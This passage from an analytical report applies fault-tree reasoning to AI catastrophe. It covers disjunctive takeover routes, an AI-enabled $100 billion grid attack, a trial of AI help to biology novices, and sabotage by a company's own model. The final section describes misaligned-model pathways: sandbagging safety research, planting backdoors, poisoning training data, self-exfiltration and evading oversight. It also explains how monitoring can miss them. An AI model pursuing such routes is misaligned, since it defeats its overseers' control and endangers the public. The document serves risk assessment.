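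Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, calls arguments of this kind the multiple-stage fallacy. He argues that people who split an event into stages tend to forget that success at one stage makes success at the next more likely, avoid probabilities close to 100%, and overlook routes that skip a stage. His example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination. A 50% chance of surviving each stage gave Trump a 2% chance overall. Trump won the nomination the next year.

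One unexpected outcome is weak evidence about a forecast's quality, but it is worrying that small underestimates compound when probabilities are multiplied. If six premises each have a true conditional probability of 95%, the conclusion has a probability of 74%. A cautious analyst who estimates each at 80% gets 26%.

In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018), Kaj Sotala argues that an AI could do catastrophic damage without being able to take over the world, which would remove one of the requirements in Barrett and Baum's tree. Sotala also describes several ways an AI might gain power. It might improve itself rapidly, use a particular skill such as hacking or persuasion, act in combination with other AI systems, or benefit as people gradually hand over decisions to it. Containment can also fail in more than one way, since people might release the AI deliberately. Nate Soares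 of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute goes further in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), arguing that survival, rather than catastrophe, requires many things to go right.

Carlsmith's report acknowledges that a long chain of premises can bias the answer downwards, and its conditional probabilities are meant to deal with part of the problem. They do not cover catastrophes that make a premise false. But a long list of alternatives can mislead too. Suppose that every route requires an AI whose aims conflict with people's (M), and write R₁ to R₁₀ for ten routes to catastrophe:

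T = M·(R₁ + R₂ + … + R₁₀)

If M has a probability of 0.2, and each of the ten routes independently has a 10% chance of succeeding given M, then P(T) is about 0.13. An analyst who leaves out M and treats the routes as ten independent dangers gets 0.65. Adding more routes cannot raise P(T) above P(M).

Carlsmith and Sotala could therefore both be right, since a tree can have many routes under one shared requirement. Sotala's list is a stronger objection to safety claims based on limiting a particular skill than to those based on limiting the shared requirement. An AI that cannot hack might persuade people instead, and one to which people have handed over important decisions might need neither skill.

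### A $100 billion attack on the power grid

GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* analyses a much more specific top event, an AI-enabled cyberattack on the American grid that causes $100 billion of economic damage. GovAI estimates that this would take a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week, or about $140 of damage per person-day without power.

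The disruption would be roughly 10,000 times as great as in any cyberattack on a grid so far. The December 2015 cyberattack in Ukraine cut power to about 225,000 customers for up to six hours, or at most about 56,000 customer-days.

GovAI considers two pathways. The attackers could physically damage critical equipment, or they could trigger a cascading blackout, in which each failure overloads another part of the grid, and then keep the power from coming back. Let W be an attacker willing to do this, K the capacity to coordinate the operation, D the skills to damage the equipment, B the skills to start the blackout and S the skills to sustain it. A simplified tree is

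T = W·K·(D + B·S)

with the minimal cut sets {W, K, D} and {W, K, B, S}.

D, B and S are bundles of technical skills. The two pathways probably share some of these skills, such as getting into control networks, but GovAI found no single narrow technical bottleneck. K appears to be the binding constraint, because the attackers would have to combine many different capabilities against dozens to hundreds of targets.

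Testing a model on one target at a time could easily miss K. Suppose an attack has to succeed at 50 sites, and each attempt independently has a 90% chance of working. Attackers who can run only 50 operations at once will succeed at all of them about once in 200 tries. Attackers who can run 60 at once, and need any 50 to work, will succeed 97% of the time. Both groups are equally skilled at each site, so a test of that skill would not tell them apart.

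The top event is so large that K is necessary, provided no single point of failure could black out 100 million people for a week. This argument is stronger than one based on a list of past attacks, but it still depends on how the grid is built. If many sites shared a weakness, an attacker might need far fewer separate operations.

Whether limiting K in AI models would reduce the risk depends on who the attackers are. According to GovAI, the most capable states may already be able to carry out such an attack. Outside an active conflict, the prospect of retaliation or escalation seems to deter them, so for them W is the unlikely event and limiting K in models would change little. Less skilled groups lack K, and an AI model might supply it.

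GovAI concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly safeguards designed specifically for it. A model that enabled less skilled groups to attack on this scale would probably pose more serious risks in other fields. This is a good reason not to set a threshold for the scenario, as long as developers have thresholds in those other fields and can tell when a model crosses them.

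GovAI thinks that attacks causing $10 billion of damage look qualitatively easier and might make more useful thresholds. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) suggests another reason to consider smaller attacks. It models two acts of sabotage by some of the world's most capable cyber organisations, one against a regional utility with about 500,000 customers and one against a large part of the American grid. In both, the attackers limit the damage to avoid the strongest retaliation. The larger attack is meant to cause billions of dollars of damage, well short of GovAI's $100 billion.

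An attacker who would never risk a $100 billion attack may therefore be willing to attempt a smaller one, which also needs less coordination. W and K both become more likely as the damage shrinks, and a cap calculated for the $100 billion attack does not apply to the $10 billion one.

### Biological misuse and laboratory skill

Arguments about biological weapons often treat practical laboratory skill as the missing input, because people acquire much of it by doing the work rather than by reading. For a deliberate attack with an agent that somebody first has to make, the tree in outline is

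T = W·M·K·L

where W is the intent, M the materials and equipment, K the knowledge and planning, and L the successful completion of the laboratory work. L is in every cut set for a physical reason, since the agent will not make itself. However, either a novice who has learned how to do the work (N) or a trained person (H) could complete it, so L = N + H. A model that cannot teach a novice blocks at most one of these inputs.

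*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI makes N more likely. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Working alone, the participants attempted five tasks that together model the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence.

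Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 of the 153 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the people who judged success did not know which group each participant was in.

The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), and the difference was not statistically significant. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

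Other results suggest that the models helped a little. In one core task, growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the internet group on 21 of them. An analysis that pooled the tasks after the trial estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

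The trial is close to the limit eval that Karnofsky proposed, and it is much better evidence than a written test. It gives reason to doubt that a high score on biology questions translates directly into laboratory success, but it does not establish a low upper limit on the risk.

One reason is that so few people finished. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed about 13 to show a significant benefit, so the main comparison could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate.

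The success rates were not especially low either. Five novices finished in eight weeks without AI. Four of the 77 participants in the AI group succeeded, so the true rate for that group could be as high as 13%. A 13% rate would be a weak cap on L even if no trained person took part. This laboratory figure is hard to apply to real attackers, who would have to obtain their own equipment but might have more than eight weeks.

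The result also comes from mid-2025 models, which frequently gave wrong answers in the task that required analysing genetic sequences. Later models may not share this weakness. The trial ended nearly six months before the paper appeared in February 2026. Anthropic has since placed several of its models above CB-1, its threshold for help with known weapons. Hong and colleagues call for more testing in real laboratories as models and their users improve.

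Finally, the trial gives no information about skilled attackers, for whom H has already occurred. They might want K from a model, such as help planning or choosing between approaches. Anthropic's trials of Mythos 5.2 with experts are more relevant to that kind of help.

### Loss of control inside an AI company

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report considers a kind of loss of control that could begin inside the company. A model with powerful access to an organisation's systems would use that access to tamper with the systems, or with the organisation's decisions, in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The report describes eight pathways, including holding back effort on safety research, planting backdoors in code, corrupting the training data of future models, copying itself to outside computers and undermining decisions in major governments.

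For any of these to succeed, the model must have harmful aims (M), the company must fail to stop it, and the model must be able to carry out the pathway (H₁ to H₈). The company might fail because the model can deliberately evade oversight (C), or because oversight misses the behaviour anyway (N). If the same oversight covers every pathway, a simplified tree is

T = M·(C + N)·(H₁ + H₂ + … + H₈)

Anthropic opens by claiming that its models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", which concerns C. Much of the later argument depends on this claim, because a lack of observed sabotage is reassuring only if the models could not have hidden sabotage. But C is not necessary for harm to occur. Eight of the tree's 16 minimal cut sets contain N instead, so poor monitoring can let harm through even when the model is bad at hiding. For example, Anthropic's first search for cybersecurity incidents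 missed the one from January.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed, for METR, the argument in Anthropic's report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. This reasoning amounts to a single-capability bound, except that the limit is on general ability.

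They judged the rest of the case much more harshly, calling the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In the simplified tree, nobody has ruled out M and N is more likely than it appeared, so most of the reassurance has to come from the H terms.

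The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly lightweight. They relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could veto publication. However, the company made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

A claim that the models have limited capabilities has to cover every pathway to catastrophe, and different pathways require different abilities. A model that copies itself to outside computers has to get past security and find somewhere to run. A model that secretly does poor safety research may need only enough research skill to make its failures convincing. Anthropic argues partly that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe, which is the kind of reasoning Yudkowsky criticises.

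Anthropic also claims that its list of pathways is sufficient. It has evidently thought about them carefully, but it gives no principle to show why the list is sufficient.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low, and found the risk low partly because Opus 4 had limited capabilities. Anthropic also argued that its assessment would apply to future models within a stated scope. Reusing an assessment saves work, but such a scope has to exclude any model whose new abilities would undermine the original argument, and developers may not recognise those abilities in time.

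Automated AI research makes this harder because it could speed up the growth of all the other abilities. The usual tests had become too easy for Anthropic's models by February 2026, when METR found that the company's claim about the models' research ability rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November, and this time METR had access to extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Both can be true because the threshold is meant to give warning before the models become dangerous. But a developer that relies on its models' limited ability needs to know whether they have crossed it.

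In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks it is hard to confidently bound the risk of losing control of AI, even for a few months ahead. Nobody knows whether AI that improves AI will suddenly produce systems capable of toppling states. Cotra also considers companies' current safety claims too imprecise for outsiders to verify or disprove, and wants investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible. For a bound that relies on an AI lacking certain abilities, that would mean stating which abilities are missing, how testers looked for them and what result would show that the bound had failed.

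### Which capabilities are narrow enough to limit

Each of the four hazards requires some ability or achievement in every minimal cut set, but most of these requirements are very broad:

| Hazard | In every minimal cut set | Reason | Could a developer measure or limit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover through self-improvement | AI that can improve itself | The definition of the top event | Measurable in part, but developers want AI that can do research |
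| $100 billion grid attack | Coordination of many operations | The scale of the damage | Measurable in large simulations, but hard to separate from useful work |
| Attack with a laboratory-made agent | Successful laboratory work | Physical necessity | Help for novices is measurable, but trained people do not need it |
| Sabotage by a company's own model | Enough ability to complete at least one pathway | The definition of the top event | Only by testing many different abilities |

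The narrow skills that are easiest to test, such as breaking into one network or teaching one laboratory technique, appear in only some of the cut sets. A capability broad enough to appear in all of them may be the general ability that customers pay for. For example, an assistant that can manage 60 software projects at once has much of the coordination ability that a grid attack requires.

Biology comes closest to having a capability that is both necessary and limited. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns expertise that few people have, and most customers would hardly notice if a model lacked it. A limit on the model's expertise would cover only weapons that require it, and would not stop attackers who are already experts. For known weapons, where more people have the skills, the trial with novices gives a developer much less to rely on.

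Several of the necessary events are not AI capabilities. An attack with a laboratory-made agent needs materials, and a state that attacks the grid must be willing to risk retaliation. Governments can restrict the materials and try to keep the threat of retaliation credible without anyone having to show what an AI model cannot do. A better model might still help an attacker get round the restrictions or avoid being identified.
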